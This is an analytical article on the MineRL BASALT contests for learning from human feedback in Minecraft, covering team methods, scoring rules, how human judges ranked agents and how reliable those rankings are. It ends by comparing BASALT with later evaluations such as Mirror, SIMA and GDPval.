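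Each team submitted its training code along with its trained agents. The organisers never ran most of this code, but for the top teams they inspected it, retrained the agents and checked that the new ones behaved like the originals. The scores still came from the submitted agents. Retraining was meant to catch cheating, such as training an agent on forbidden simulator data and submitting different code that followed the rules. In 2021 the organisers found no discrepancy large enough to disqualify anyone.

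The rules allowed four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback for retraining, shared across all four tasks. According to the proposal, such limits were meant to keep retraining affordable, prevent the team with the largest network and the most feedback from winning automatically, and encourage methods that use feedback efficiently. An early draft had suggested five hours of feedback per task, twice the final amount.

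The rules allowed any feedback channel, but the practical conditions suited some better than others. The organisers' contractors gave live feedback over a remote connection, after reading at most ten pages of instructions. AIcrowd warned that the connection might make it hard for contractors to play Minecraft well. They would still be able to choose between two videos, but would find it difficult to demonstrate a task or take over from a failing agent. The training program might also have to wait several hours for a contractor, although this time did not count towards the four days.

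### What ten hours of feedback could buy

The judges of the 2022 contest took 5.12 minutes on average to compare two attempts. At that pace, ten hours is enough for about 117 comparisons of whole attempts, or 29 per task. Even if annotators could declare a draw, 29 answers would provide at most 46 bits of information.

Annotators might work faster than the judges, who also had a page of questions to answer. If annotators only watched two attempts side by side and picked one, the length of the task would determine how fast they worked. The following table gives each task two and a half of the ten hours. It assumes that both agents use the full time limit and that annotators watch at normal speed. The last column shows how many demonstrations an experienced player could record in the same time.

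| Task | Comparisons of full-length attempts | Demonstrations of average length |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | 50 | 150 |
| Waterfall | 30 | 107 |
| Animal pen | 30 | 75 |
| House | 12 | 23 |

A team could collect far more comparisons by showing annotators short clips. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' annotators, ten hours would yield 7,200 to 12,000 comparisons, more than the 5,500 they used for an Atari game. But a clip of one or two seconds cannot show whether a house matches its village. If annotators compare whole attempts, the team gets too few comparisons to teach an agent a task from scratch, so it has to get most of the behaviour from another source and use the comparisons to refine it.

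For the 2022 contest, the organisers released a large set of demonstrations. The BEDD paper gives the total as 361 hours, 36 times the limit on live feedback, while the contest report by Milani and colleagues gives over 600 hours. The number of demonstrations per task rose from between 40 and 80 to between 778 (for the house) and 5,466 (for the cave). Teams could use them without using any of their ten hours of live feedback, so imitation was the obvious place to start.

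### 2021: three winners without live feedback

Shah and colleagues report that none of the top teams in the first contest used live human feedback. The leading teams scored as follows. The scores are normalised TrueSkill ratings, on which 0 is the average of the submitted agents:

| Team | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
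| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

KAIROS combined learning with hand-written code. The team trained an image classifier on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise features such as caves, mountains and animals. A second component estimated the agent's position from its past movements. The agent learned navigation from the demonstrations, and the code determined when it switched from walking to a scripted routine. In the cave task, for example, the script ended the attempt as soon as the classifier detected with high confidence that the agent was in a cave.

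The team came first because of its score on the waterfall task. Its average over the other three tasks was −0.05, an ordinary result. Averaging across tasks can rank a specialized method above a more general one, especially when the margin is as small as it was here.

The obsidian team used one learning algorithm, IQ-Learn, for all four tasks, with few changes between them. IQ-Learn estimates each action's long-run value from demonstrations, and the team gave its agent a network with a memory. On the waterfall task, this agent learned to stay nearby after pouring the water and then end the attempt, instead of wandering off. Shah and colleagues describe this behaviour as an important difference between success and failure on the task.

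NotYourRL came closest to the kind of method the organisers had in mind. The team planned to train a reward model on people's comparisons of short clips and then train the agent on its scores. It ran out of time to collect human answers, so it wrote a program that labelled the pairs by three rules:

1. A clip from a human demonstration beats a clip by the agent.
2. A clip by the agent beats a clip of random actions.
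3. A later clip in an attempt beats an earlier one.

The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its scores did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left this stage out and submitted the agent trained by imitation. The team suggests that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. A model could satisfy the first two rules by recognising how smoothly people move the camera, without learning anything about waterfalls. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will be useful, particularly if the examples being compared differ in some obvious way unrelated to the task.

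This result provides little evidence about human comparisons, because the team never collected any. It shows how the contest's schedule and tools affected which feedback channels teams could test. AIcrowd had suggested that teams start with demonstrations, use comparisons for general improvement and add corrections for specific faults, such as pointing out when the agent should have made a waterfall. It also warned that implementing every type would probably be too ambitious.

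The first contest received 271 submissions, compared with 1,190 for MineRL Diamond, a related contest with an explicit reward. Only about five teams did more than modify or extend the cloning baseline. Shah and colleagues suspect that the lack of a reward discouraged people because they had no quick way to tell whether a change had helped.

### A pre-trained player and a task with a reward

For 2022 the organisers added an introductory track to let newcomers learn the software. Its task was to obtain a diamond shovel, starting from nothing, and a program could score it. The agent earned points for each new stage, such as obtaining the next tool or material, and 2,048 points for the shovel itself. Its final score was its best result in 20 attempts. These scores did not count towards the main contest.

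Submissions rose to 504, which the organisers attribute partly to this track. However, the results of teams that went beyond the baselines were similar to those of the previous year, so Milani and colleagues think the growth came mainly from less experienced teams. An easy entry track can attract participants to a benchmark without producing more research on its main question.

The larger change in the second contest was that teams could start from VPT (Video PreTraining), a set of OpenAI models that play Minecraft from the screen image using a keyboard and mouse. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback*, the abstract for that contest, explains that pre-trained models had become impressively capable and that researchers now had to work out how to direct them towards useful tasks.

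OpenAI had paid people to play while it recorded their screens and actions. It used these recordings to train a model that infers a player's actions from video alone. It then used that model to label a much larger collection of gameplay videos from the web, and trained VPT to copy the labelled actions. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, report about 2,000 hours of paid play and 70,000 hours of web video. After further training, one VPT model obtained diamonds in 20% of its attempts.

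The controls also became harder that year. According to AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, agents now had to open the inventory and use the mouse to craft items, as people do. Any difference in results between the two years therefore reflects the combined effect of the pre-trained model, the extra demonstrations and the new controls.

Milani and colleagues observed that in 2022 all the agents could find their way around the world. They differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The organisers' new baseline was VPT fine-tuned by behavioural cloning on each task's demonstrations.

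### 2022: scripts ahead of preference learning

The main results of the second contest were as follows, with the two human players and an agent that acted at random for comparison:

| Agent | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
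| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp won with an approach similar to the previous winner's. The team noticed that in every task the agent walks around, looks for something such as a cave or flat ground, and then does the job. They used VPT, fine-tuned on the cave videos, to move the agent around. Once image detectors found the target, a script took over. For the house task, the script contained fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors, and used the lines visible on the screen to keep the agent facing the right way.

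UniTeam and voggite relied on demonstrations. UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the situation most like its own and copied what the player had done next. It searched again when the two situations differed too much, or after at most 128 steps (6.4 seconds). The voggite team improved the cloning baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions. It also wrote rules for what should follow those actions. For example, after pouring the water, the agent was more likely to start climbing down to take a picture of it.

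KAIROS and KABasalt were the preference-learning teams. KAIROS, which had won in 2021 with scripts, now trained its agent on demonstrations while people compared videos of the agent's attempts. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model built on VPT, and trained the agent both to imitate the demonstrations and to earn a high predicted reward. KABasalt also planned to train a reward model on comparisons, after first training its agent by imitation. Its main achievement was connecting VPT to existing software for imitation and reinforcement learning, which had incompatible interfaces.

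Both teams finished just below the cloning baseline, and KAIROS fell from first place to ninth of the eleven listed teams. The differences of 0.04 and 0.06 from the baseline are too small to establish that learning from preferences made the agents worse. KAIROS scored slightly higher than the baseline on the cave and house tasks, and lower on the waterfall and pen tasks.

The ranking also cannot isolate the effect of the comparisons, because KAIROS differed from the baseline in both its imitation algorithm and its use of preferences, and the organisers did not evaluate its agent without the comparisons. The limit on computing was another handicap for methods that learn by trial and error. Four days on a single graphics processor leaves one day for each of the four tasks. At normal speed, one copy of the game can run 120 full-length attempts at the house task in a day. Cloning needs no new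 attempts because it learns from existing recordings.

These results also cast doubt on task length as a measure of difficulty. GoUp did much better on the house, the longest task, than on the cave, the shortest. The year before, no team had made real progress on the house. People take a long time to build a house because they place many blocks, but a script can repeat the same placements on any flat ground. Finding a cave takes people a minute, but no fixed sequence of actions leads to one. Task length may predict difficulty better for agents that learn a whole task from demonstrations than for agents that use scripts, so a benchmark that uses length to measure difficulty should check that measure against several kinds of method.

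### What the organisers wanted and what the ranking rewarded

The organisers hoped to promote general techniques for learning from feedback. They expected that counting all four tasks equally would discourage hard-coding, since a team would have to write new code for each. In both years the winner wrote such code anyway. Milani and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that teams can usually place high in such competitions without meaningfully following the intent.

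The limit on feedback did not prevent this either, because it applied only to live feedback during retraining. In 2021, KAIROS labelled 82,000 images, which would have taken almost 23 hours at one second each, more than twice the ten-hour limit. In 2022, GoUp labelled about 26,000 images from the supplied videos. The rules also set no limit on programming time. Teams could put unlimited human effort into scripts and image labels, but had only ten hours across all four tasks for people to compare their agents' attempts.

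There is a good case for such open rules, because people who need houses should know if a script builds them better than an agent trained on comparisons. Shah and colleagues also found the rules easy to administer. Participants asked hardly any questions about what was permitted, since any method that solved a task counted as progress. A script is arguably a form of feedback too, because the organisers defined feedback as any information about what the designer intends.

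A contest that allows scripts measures how well teams solve four known tasks, not how well a method learns what people want. GoUp's routine for building walls is no help to someone who wants an agent to build a bridge. Writing that routine also took programming skills, whereas almost anyone can compare two videos. A researcher choosing between comparisons and corrections as forms of feedback would learn very little from the 2022 ranking.

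To remedy this, the organisers paid for research separately. AIcrowd announced prizes for work such as informative negative results, the best agent of a particular type, or guidelines on which kind of feedback to use at each stage. Five advisers then read about the methods, watched the agents and each awarded $1,000. UniTeam and KABasalt received two votes each and KAIROS one. The advisers generally preferred elegant and ambitious ideas, even from teams with low scores.

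KAIROS and KABasalt received these prizes for work that would not have counted in the ranking. However, the prizes were small next to the $7,000 for first place, and they depended on the advisers' impressions of how promising a method was. The largest award, $100,000, depended instead on performance, whatever the method. It was available for agents that judges preferred to human demonstrations at least half the time on three of the four tasks, but no agent came close to winning it.

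Milani and colleagues also recommend offering varied baselines, so that participants have working code for the methods the organisers want to encourage. This would reduce the work of making software fit together, which took up much of KABasalt's effort. Shah and colleagues had already asked for more baselines after the first contest, and AIcrowd had mentioned on its 2021 page that a baseline using comparisons might follow. In 2022 the supplied baseline was still behavioural cloning.

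Stricter rules would tackle the problem more directly. MineRL Diamond limits the methods participants may use, to stop them from building in their own knowledge of the game. According to Milani and colleagues, the drawback is the work of checking compliance and repeatedly explaining what the rules allow. It would also be hard to decide what to forbid in BASALT, because Voggite's rule about what happens after the agent pours water is partly a script, and so is almost any choice of which actions to ignore.

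Organisers could avoid drawing that line by keeping one task secret. After the deadline, they could run each finalist's training code on the new task, with new demonstrations and a fixed amount of live feedback, and have people judge the result. Scripts for waterfalls and houses would be useless there, so the organisers would not have to ban them. They already retrained finalists, but they would also have to collect demonstrations for the new task, and the code would have to work without help from the team that wrote it. To learn what the feedback contributed, they could train each agent a second time without it. Both changes would make the contest more expensive, but they would apply only to the finalists.

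### Mirror: learning from videos without actions

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues published results on the same four tasks for a method called Mirror. It learns from videos of people playing, without any record of which keys they pressed, and has two parts. A *video planner* generates a short video of what a skilled player would see next. A second model works out which actions would produce that video. The second model starts with no knowledge of the controls and learns them by practising:

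1. The planner looks at what the agent has seen so far and generates the next moments of play.
2. The second model guesses the actions, and the agent carries them out with some random variation.
3. The game shows what those actions actually did.
4. The second model trains on the actions and their actual results, and the cycle begins again.

A failed guess is still useful because it shows the model what those actions do. The planner then makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up. If the agent gets stuck, for instance because it has never mined a block, the planner keeps proposing the same step until a random variation produces it. After that, the model has an example to learn from.

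Ryu and colleagues trained the planner on about 2,900 hours of the recordings that OpenAI had paid for, leaving out the actions, and then on the BASALT demonstrations for each task. The second model practised for five hours of game time. They also tested a version whose second model had learned from recorded human actions instead. The success rates were:

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
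|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, no recorded actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT with cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Human players | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

They also scored two models from 2025 that act on written instructions. JARVIS-VLA found a cave in 36% of attempts and OpenHA in 45%, but neither completed any of the other tasks.

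Mirror is the first method in these comparisons to make waterfalls using only learned behaviour. GoUp's script could pour water but then sometimes froze underwater, whereas Mirror had learned from the videos how people get out. However, the evaluation used only 11 seeds per task, and Mirror's percentages correspond to 9 caves found and 4 waterfalls made. The 95% confidence intervals for its success rate are about 48% to 98% on the cave task and 11% to 69% on the waterfall task.

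Ryu and colleagues state that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks. It does so on the cave, but it only equals GoUp, a scripted agent from 2022, on the waterfall. Four years after the second contest, GoUp is still ahead on the pen and the house, the two tasks that require building. Across all four tasks, GoUp succeeded on 20 of 44 attempts and Mirror on 13.

Mirror would also have exceeded the contest's compute limit. Training its planner took roughly 4,700 hours on H200 graphics processors, while the contest allowed 96 hours on one much older and slower card. Its results are good evidence that more can be learned from demonstration videos than the 2022 teams managed to learn. Mirror uses no live feedback, so its results do not show whether such feedback is valuable.

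The results from Ryu and colleagues are also not BASALT scores in the strict sense, because the benchmark's rules require human judges for the final evaluation. Ryu and colleagues used fixed criteria instead, for fairness. An agent succeeds on the cave task if it enters a cave or ravine. On the waterfall task, it must place the water and have the waterfall in view at the end, and running out of time counts as taking the picture.

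Fixed criteria have a clear advantage over a ranking, because a success rate of 36% keeps its meaning when other agents join the comparison. However, the waterfall criterion does not cover whether the waterfall is beautiful or the picture scenic, and such a measure can miss a lot. On the house task, GoUp and human players look almost equal by success rate, at 91% and 100%, but the judges in 2022 gave GoUp's houses a score of 1.11 and the two humans' houses 2.28 and 2.34. Researchers could check whether the same is true of Mirror's waterfalls by showing them to judges beside the 2022 recordings, which are publicly available for this purpose.

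## How the BASALT agents were judged, and how far the rankings can be trusted

The organisers of the 2022 contest published the videos, the judging form and the judges' answers, so outsiders can check much of how they produced the ranking. They published less about the 2021 ranking, which came from a similar procedure with different judges.

### One comparison in 2022

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk followed a link to a page on AIcrowd's site. The software picked one of the four tasks at random, then used the agents' current TrueSkill ratings to choose the two agents whose comparison would most reduce the uncertainty in the ranking. The videos of the two agents came from the same seed, so if one agent started close to a cave, the other did too.

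The page showed the task description and the two videos side by side, under the names "Left Player" and "Right Player". For the waterfall task, the form had four parts:

1. **Factual questions.** Did each player create a waterfall, and did the video end with the player looking at it?
2. **Comparative questions.** Which player moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human? The judge could answer left, right, draw or "not applicable".
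3. **Overall verdict.** Which player was better: left, right or draw?
4. **Justification.** The judge explained the verdict in at least 100 characters.

The other tasks had their own questions. The pen form had six factual questions, such as whether the pen held at least two animals of the same kind. The house form had only one, about harm to the village, followed by seven comparisons.

Judges were told in the instructions that the specific questions might help them reach the overall verdict. This probably made the verdicts more consistent, but it also let the organisers' checklist partly influence what counted as a good attempt. A judge who has just answered six factual questions about two animal pens may prefer the one with more ticks, even if the other suits the village better.

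The timings in the paper on the BEDD dataset suggest that judges did not always watch the videos to the end. Comparing two houses took 375 seconds on average, including the questions and the justification, while each attempt could last up to 720 seconds. If both agents used the full time, a judge who took the average time could not have watched either video completely at normal speed. Some attempts ended early, and a judge could skip a few minutes of aimless walking without missing much, but might also have missed an agent knocking a hole in a villager's wall halfway through.

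### Screening, cost and the written justification

Workers could see the job only if they had completed at least 10,000 other jobs on the platform, with an approval rate of at least 99%. They then took a short multiple-choice quiz about Minecraft. One question showed a monster and offered the names creeper, beeper, leaper and reaper. To pass, a worker had to correctly tick or leave blank at least 65% of the boxes, while random answers would get about 50% right. The quiz could filter out people who did not know the game, but it did not test whether they could judge how well an agent had made a waterfall. In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues had planned to calibrate judges by first showing them how good particular attempts were. The 2022 page offered example videos, but judges could ignore them.

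Milani and colleagues removed 417 of the 3,466 answers (12%), leaving 3,049 from 65 workers. No worker gave more than about 10% of the answers, which the organisers regard as a sign of healthy diversity. However, around ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, together at least a third of the total. If one of them tended to favour any agent that kept moving, this would have affected over a hundred comparisons.

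The judging took 273 hours and cost $14,849. The organisers expected each answer to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, which would have been $15 an hour. The average answer took 5.12 minutes, so workers earned about $44 an hour. Each usable verdict cost $4.87 in total. The total cost works out to about $870 for each of the 17 agents, nearly nine times the $100 per submission forecast in the 2021 proposal.

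A fixed fee per answer rewards speed. A careless worker's click on "left" also looks the same as a careful one's. A written justification is easier to check because it should mention something that happened in the videos. One judge wrote that the left player "couldn't even manage to climb the side of a mountain". The organisers read the justifications and removed answers with duplicate or irrelevant text. They say this substantially helped filter out poor answers and recommend it for future contests with human judges.

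This recommendation rests on the organisers' own experience. They did not try the form without a justification, and they do not report whether the answers they removed differed from the ones they kept. Reading the justifications also cannot reveal that a judge watched carefully but gave too much weight to something unimportant. Workers can now have a language model write a plausible justification in seconds, so the check would probably catch fewer careless answers today than in the winter of 2022–23.

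### From four ratings to one score

Each agent had a separate TrueSkill rating for each task. To combine them, the organisers of both contests first normalised the ratings within each task:

normalised score = (x − mean) / max(standard deviation, 1)

Here x is the agent's rating, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the agents' ratings on that task. The four normalised scores count equally. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents a task with widely spread ratings from determining the overall result.

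The 2021 proposal had no minimum for the standard deviation. A minimum matters when all the agents behave alike on a task. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 and two agents' ratings are 0.1 apart. Dividing by 0.2 would turn this gap into 0.5, while a minimum of 1 would leave it at 0.1. Shah and colleagues report that the typical uncertainty in one agent's rating was about 0.7, so a gap of 0.1 is almost no evidence of which agent is better. Without the minimum, that gap could still have a large effect on the final score.

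The floor changed who won in 2021. The published house scores have a standard deviation of only 0.09, and those for the cave and the pen have standard deviations of 0.55 and 0.75. Dividing each task's scores by their own standard deviation, as the proposal had planned, gives a different order:

| Team | Published score | Score without the floor |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.28 |
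| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Without the floor, KAIROS would have dropped from first to fourth, and mina, which won no prize for its score, would have come third. The floor was clearly right for the house task, on which no team made real progress. But it also gives less weight to tasks with a small spread in scores, so the waterfall task had more influence than the other three. This helped KAIROS, whose only outstanding result was on that task. Since reasonable people could prefer either rule, organisers should choose one before they see any results and publish the ranking under both.

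### Why there were fewer draws in 2022

The answers in the 2022 contest divided as follows:

| Task | Answers | Draws | Answers naming a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 201 (28%) | 521 |
| Waterfall | 682 | 210 (31%) | 472 |
| Animal pen | 914 | 404 (44%) | 510 |
| House | 731 | 320 (44%) | 411 |

Milani and colleagues collected extra answers for the pen and house tasks because judges often called those comparisons draws. This raised the number of answers naming a winner for the pen to about the same as for the cave. The house still had the fewest, although it counted for a quarter of the final score.

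The 80% draw rate given for 2021 is cited to the report on that year's contest, but the report does not contain the figure. If the figure is right, judges picked a winner in about 20 of every 100 answers in 2021, compared with 63 in 2022.

Draws can be informative, although the organisers describe them as uninformative. If two agents both stand still for five minutes, "draw" is the right answer, and TrueSkill uses it to bring their ratings closer together. A draw is uninformative only when the judge made no effort to decide, and the draw rate does not show how many draws are of each kind.

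In the later contest, most agents started from the pre-trained VPT model, so they could now find their way around. Workers on Mechanical Turk replaced a small pool of hired contractors as judges, and Milani and colleagues warn that this change may explain the difference. The comparison also included two skilled human players and a random agent, none of which appear on the 2021 leaderboard. Judges seldom need to declare a draw between a skilled player and a program.

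By a rough calculation, these three additions could explain a good part of the fall in the draw rate from 80% to 37%, but not all of it. They are involved in a third of the possible pairs among 17 agents. If every pair had been equally common and none of theirs had ended in a draw, the draw rate for the remaining pairs would have been 56%. The additions' real effect was probably smaller, because the software favoured pairs whose outcome was hard to predict.

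Fewer draws also do not prove that the judging improved, because judges who guess a winner produce fewer draws than judges who admit they cannot tell. If the 2021 recordings still exist, researchers could test whether the drop came from the agents or the judging by showing 100 of the old pairs to Mechanical Turk workers with the 2022 form, for about $490. If the workers called most of the pairs draws, the change in the agents would be the more likely explanation.

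### The organisers' doubts about the 2021 ranking

Shah and colleagues thought a second evaluation might well rank the top three teams differently, and their figures support this. If a team's score on each task has an uncertainty of 0.7 and the errors are independent, the uncertainty is about 0.35 for its average over four tasks and 0.5 for the difference between two teams' averages. KAIROS led obsidian by 0.06, so the chance that it was the better team under this scoring rule is about 55%.

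They were more confident that the top three were better than everyone else. By the same calculation, the chance that NotYourRL was really better than fourth-placed mina is roughly 85%, which is fairly strong evidence but leaves some doubt about who deserved the $2,000 for third place.

The public leaderboard that teams followed during the contest was much less reliable. According to AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*, site visitors and participants compared the videos, encouraged by a $500 lottery. Paid contractors with no part in the contest judged the final round, which reduced the risk of sabotage. The two rankings were completely different. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of comparisons behind the public leaderboard, but the change of judges may have contributed too. Teams had therefore spent months improving their agents with misleading information about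 which changes helped. The organisers recommended making such a leaderboard accurate or removing it.

In 2022 they replaced it with quick grades. Under the rules published by AIcrowd, an organiser watched one recording per task and graded it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant random behaviour, 2 baseline level and 5 human level. These grades did not count towards the final result. Like a success rate, a grade does not depend on which other agents take part, but a single recording is weak evidence about an agent that succeeds in some worlds and fails in others. Milani and colleagues do not report how well the grades predicted the final order.

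The organisers of the first contest also warned against comparing scores from different years. Judges never compared agents from the two contests, so the fall in KAIROS's score from 0.67 to −0.36 does not show that its second agent was worse.

### Many verdicts on few attempts

The 2022 rules called for comparisons to continue until the ranking of the agents stabilized. A stable ranking means that a few more verdicts from the same workers on the same videos would probably not change it much. Other workers, or new attempts by the same agents, might still produce a different ranking.

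The small number of attempts is a particular weakness. The contest report mentions 10 seeds for each task, and the dataset paper lists 11. Each agent averaged about 90 comparisons per task, so if there was one recording per seed, judges watched each recording eight or nine times. An agent that succeeds in half of all possible worlds has a 17% chance of succeeding in no more than three out of ten. Having more people judge the same ten recordings does not correct for an unlucky set of worlds.

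TrueSkill nevertheless treats every verdict as a new match with a new performance by each agent, so it overstates how certain the ratings are. For the same money, the organisers could have learned more about each agent by recording it on 50 seeds and showing each video once or twice, since recording takes computing time but no human time.

### Turning the contest into a benchmark

Milani and colleagues released BEDD in 2023 so that researchers could evaluate new agents without repeating the whole contest. The evaluation part contains the videos and verdicts for 13 teams' agents, the cloning baseline, the random agent and the two human players. A researcher adds a new agent in four steps:

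1. Run the agent on the 11 listed seeds for each task and record the attempts.
2. Add the recordings to the evaluation website, whose code is part of the release.
3. Recruit human judges to compare the new recordings with the stored ones.
4. Combine the new verdicts with the old ones and recalculate the TrueSkill ratings.

The stored agents took part in about 359 comparisons each. Giving a new agent the same number would take about 30 hours of judging and cost roughly $1,750 at the 2022 rate. That is far less than the full contest cost, but a program that checks for success costs almost nothing to run. Ryu and colleagues, for instance, replaced the required human judges with fixed criteria when they tested Mirror. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), by the second-placed UniTeam, reprints the contest scores as its human evaluation, so it needed no new judging.

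### What the detailed questions add

The detailed questions reveal weaknesses that a count of successes would miss, such as GoUp's badly photographed waterfalls, and can help a team find out what to fix. GoUp's overall score of 0.31 on the cave task, for example, doesn't show which parts of the task its agent did well or badly. Milani and colleagues found that the agent was reasonably good at searching and at heading for places likely to have caves, but struggled to find one. They suspect that its cave detector was at fault.

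They suggest using the random agent to check the judges. It should do badly on every question except the one about harming the village, because an agent that wanders without a plan rarely damages anything. If judges praised the style of its houses, their answers would be suspect. Since even a random agent can avoid harm, a good score on that question means little unless the agent also built something.

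For the questions about location and picture, the form told judges to choose "draw" if neither player had made a waterfall, so a draw can mean that the two were equally good or that both failed. An agent's location score thus depends partly on how often it and its opponents made a waterfall. To compare locations alone, researchers can use only the pairs in which both players made one, since the released file includes the answers to the factual questions.

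Neither the baselines nor the top two teams' agents beat the human players on any question. However, the human players were two of the dataset paper's authors, who presumably knew what the judges would look for. A wider group of experienced players would give a better idea of human performance and how much it varies.

### Agreement between judges

Neither the contest report nor the dataset paper gives the rate at which two judges agreed on the same pair of videos. This is the most important gap in the evidence about BASALT's reliability. UniTeam finished 0.07 ahead of voggite in 2022, and without an agreement rate it is hard to tell how easily a different group of judges could have reversed their order.

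The released data may be enough to measure how well the judges agreed. Seventeen agents form 136 pairs, so with 11 seeds and four tasks there are 5,984 possible pairs of videos. If the software had chosen among them at random with equal probability, the 3,049 verdicts would include about 780 cases in which two verdicts concern the same two videos. The real number is probably higher, because the software chose the most informative pairs more often. A researcher could use these cases to calculate kappa for each task. Where the same worker judged a pair twice, the answers would show how consistent individual judges are.

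*GAMEGO* (2026), a study of models that write computer games, was designed to measure agreement between judges. Six hired experts played both games in each pair to the end and then chose the better one. They agreed on 82% to 85% of verdicts, depending on the experiment, without correcting for chance. At six verdicts per pair, BASALT's 3,049 verdicts would have covered only about 500 pairs. Getting a second verdict on a random sample of pairs is cheaper. For 200 pairs, this would have added about $970, or 7%, to the cost of the 2022 contest.

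### How a fixed leaderboard ages

Milani and colleagues said that they did not intend to add more data to BEDD, so the stored agents are still those of 2022, but new agents are rated by new judges. The organisers did not record the 2022 judges' ages, countries or other background, so researchers cannot deliberately recruit a similar group. If today's judges care more about smooth camera movement than the 2022 judges did, a new agent with smooth camera movement would benefit, while the ratings of the old agents against one another would still reflect the earlier taste. Researchers could detect such a change by asking the new judges to repeat some of the old comparisons, such as those between GoUp and the human players.

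The seeds are public too, so a team could train its agent in the exact worlds used for the test, or even store the route to each cave. Milani and colleagues warn more generally that releasing all the data and code may lead researchers to tailor their methods to these four tasks, which would give a false impression of progress. Secret seeds would keep teams from preparing for the test worlds, but the stored agents have no recordings in those worlds, so somebody would have to get the 2022 teams' code running again to make them.

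Comparisons with the stored programs also become less informative as agents improve and beat every one of them nearly every time. Only the recordings of the two human players remain a challenge, and there are about 11 per player for each task. Two strong agents from different laboratories might both beat GoUp in 98% of comparisons, and no one would know which is better. Researchers who publish a new agent should therefore release its videos, so that the next team can compare its agent with a strong recent one.

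Adding agents also shifts the normalised scores of those already on the leaderboard. Fixing two points on the scale would largely prevent this. For example, if the random agent's average score were set to 0 and the two human players' average to 100, the cloning baseline would score 28, UniTeam 41 and GoUp 57.

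## Expert grading of tasks that take hours or days

BASALT's longest task has a twelve-minute limit, so a judge could in principle watch the whole attempt. This is impractical for work that takes a skilled person a day. In several newer evaluations, professionals judge such work, and these evaluations show which parts of BASALT's procedure still make sense for long tasks.

### Instructions that take ten seconds

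SIMA, a DeepMind project on agents that follow written instructions in 3D video games, used short tasks. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, trained the agents mainly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out, such as turning left or picking raspberries. Their own research environments could check success automatically, and in two commercial games a program checked it by reading on-screen messages. Neither method works for an instruction like making a pile of rocks to mark a spot, so people judged success from recordings.

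Each judge had played the game for at least 16 hours, and typically five judges rated each video. They had to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then followed the instruction. This rule helps to distinguish following an instruction from doing whatever seems obvious in the scene. An agent facing a knife, a board and a carrot may well cut the carrot without understanding the instruction, so Abi Raad and colleagues also recommend testing several instructions from the same starting point.

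This marking rule suits ten-second tasks because they leave little room for reasonable detours. Someone who spends seven hours on a report will open some files that turn out to be useless, but that doesn't matter if the report is good. Watching a ten-second clip five times also takes less than a minute, yet Abi Raad and colleagues describe human judging as their slowest and most expensive method.

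### GDPval: professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and, within each sector, the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a *deliverable*, the finished work that the professional produced. On average, five reviewers checked each task.

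OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. The paper gives two averages for the time a professional needs to complete them, 6.7 and 9.5 hours, and a median of 5 hours. The longest task takes 100 hours. The professionals estimated all these times themselves, and reviewers checked the estimates.

Experts from the same occupation read the request and the reference files, then ranked the model's deliverable against the human one without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a particular task. Each model made three attempts at each task and three experts graded each attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. At one hour per comparison, grading one model would take about a year of full-time work.

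In 2025, the best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human deliverable in 47.6% of comparisons. Much stronger models have come out since.

### How far the experts agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between two experts who graded the same deliverable as

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H is 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if she prefers the human's, and ½ for a tie. A win and a tie therefore count as half an agreement. The average was 71%. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

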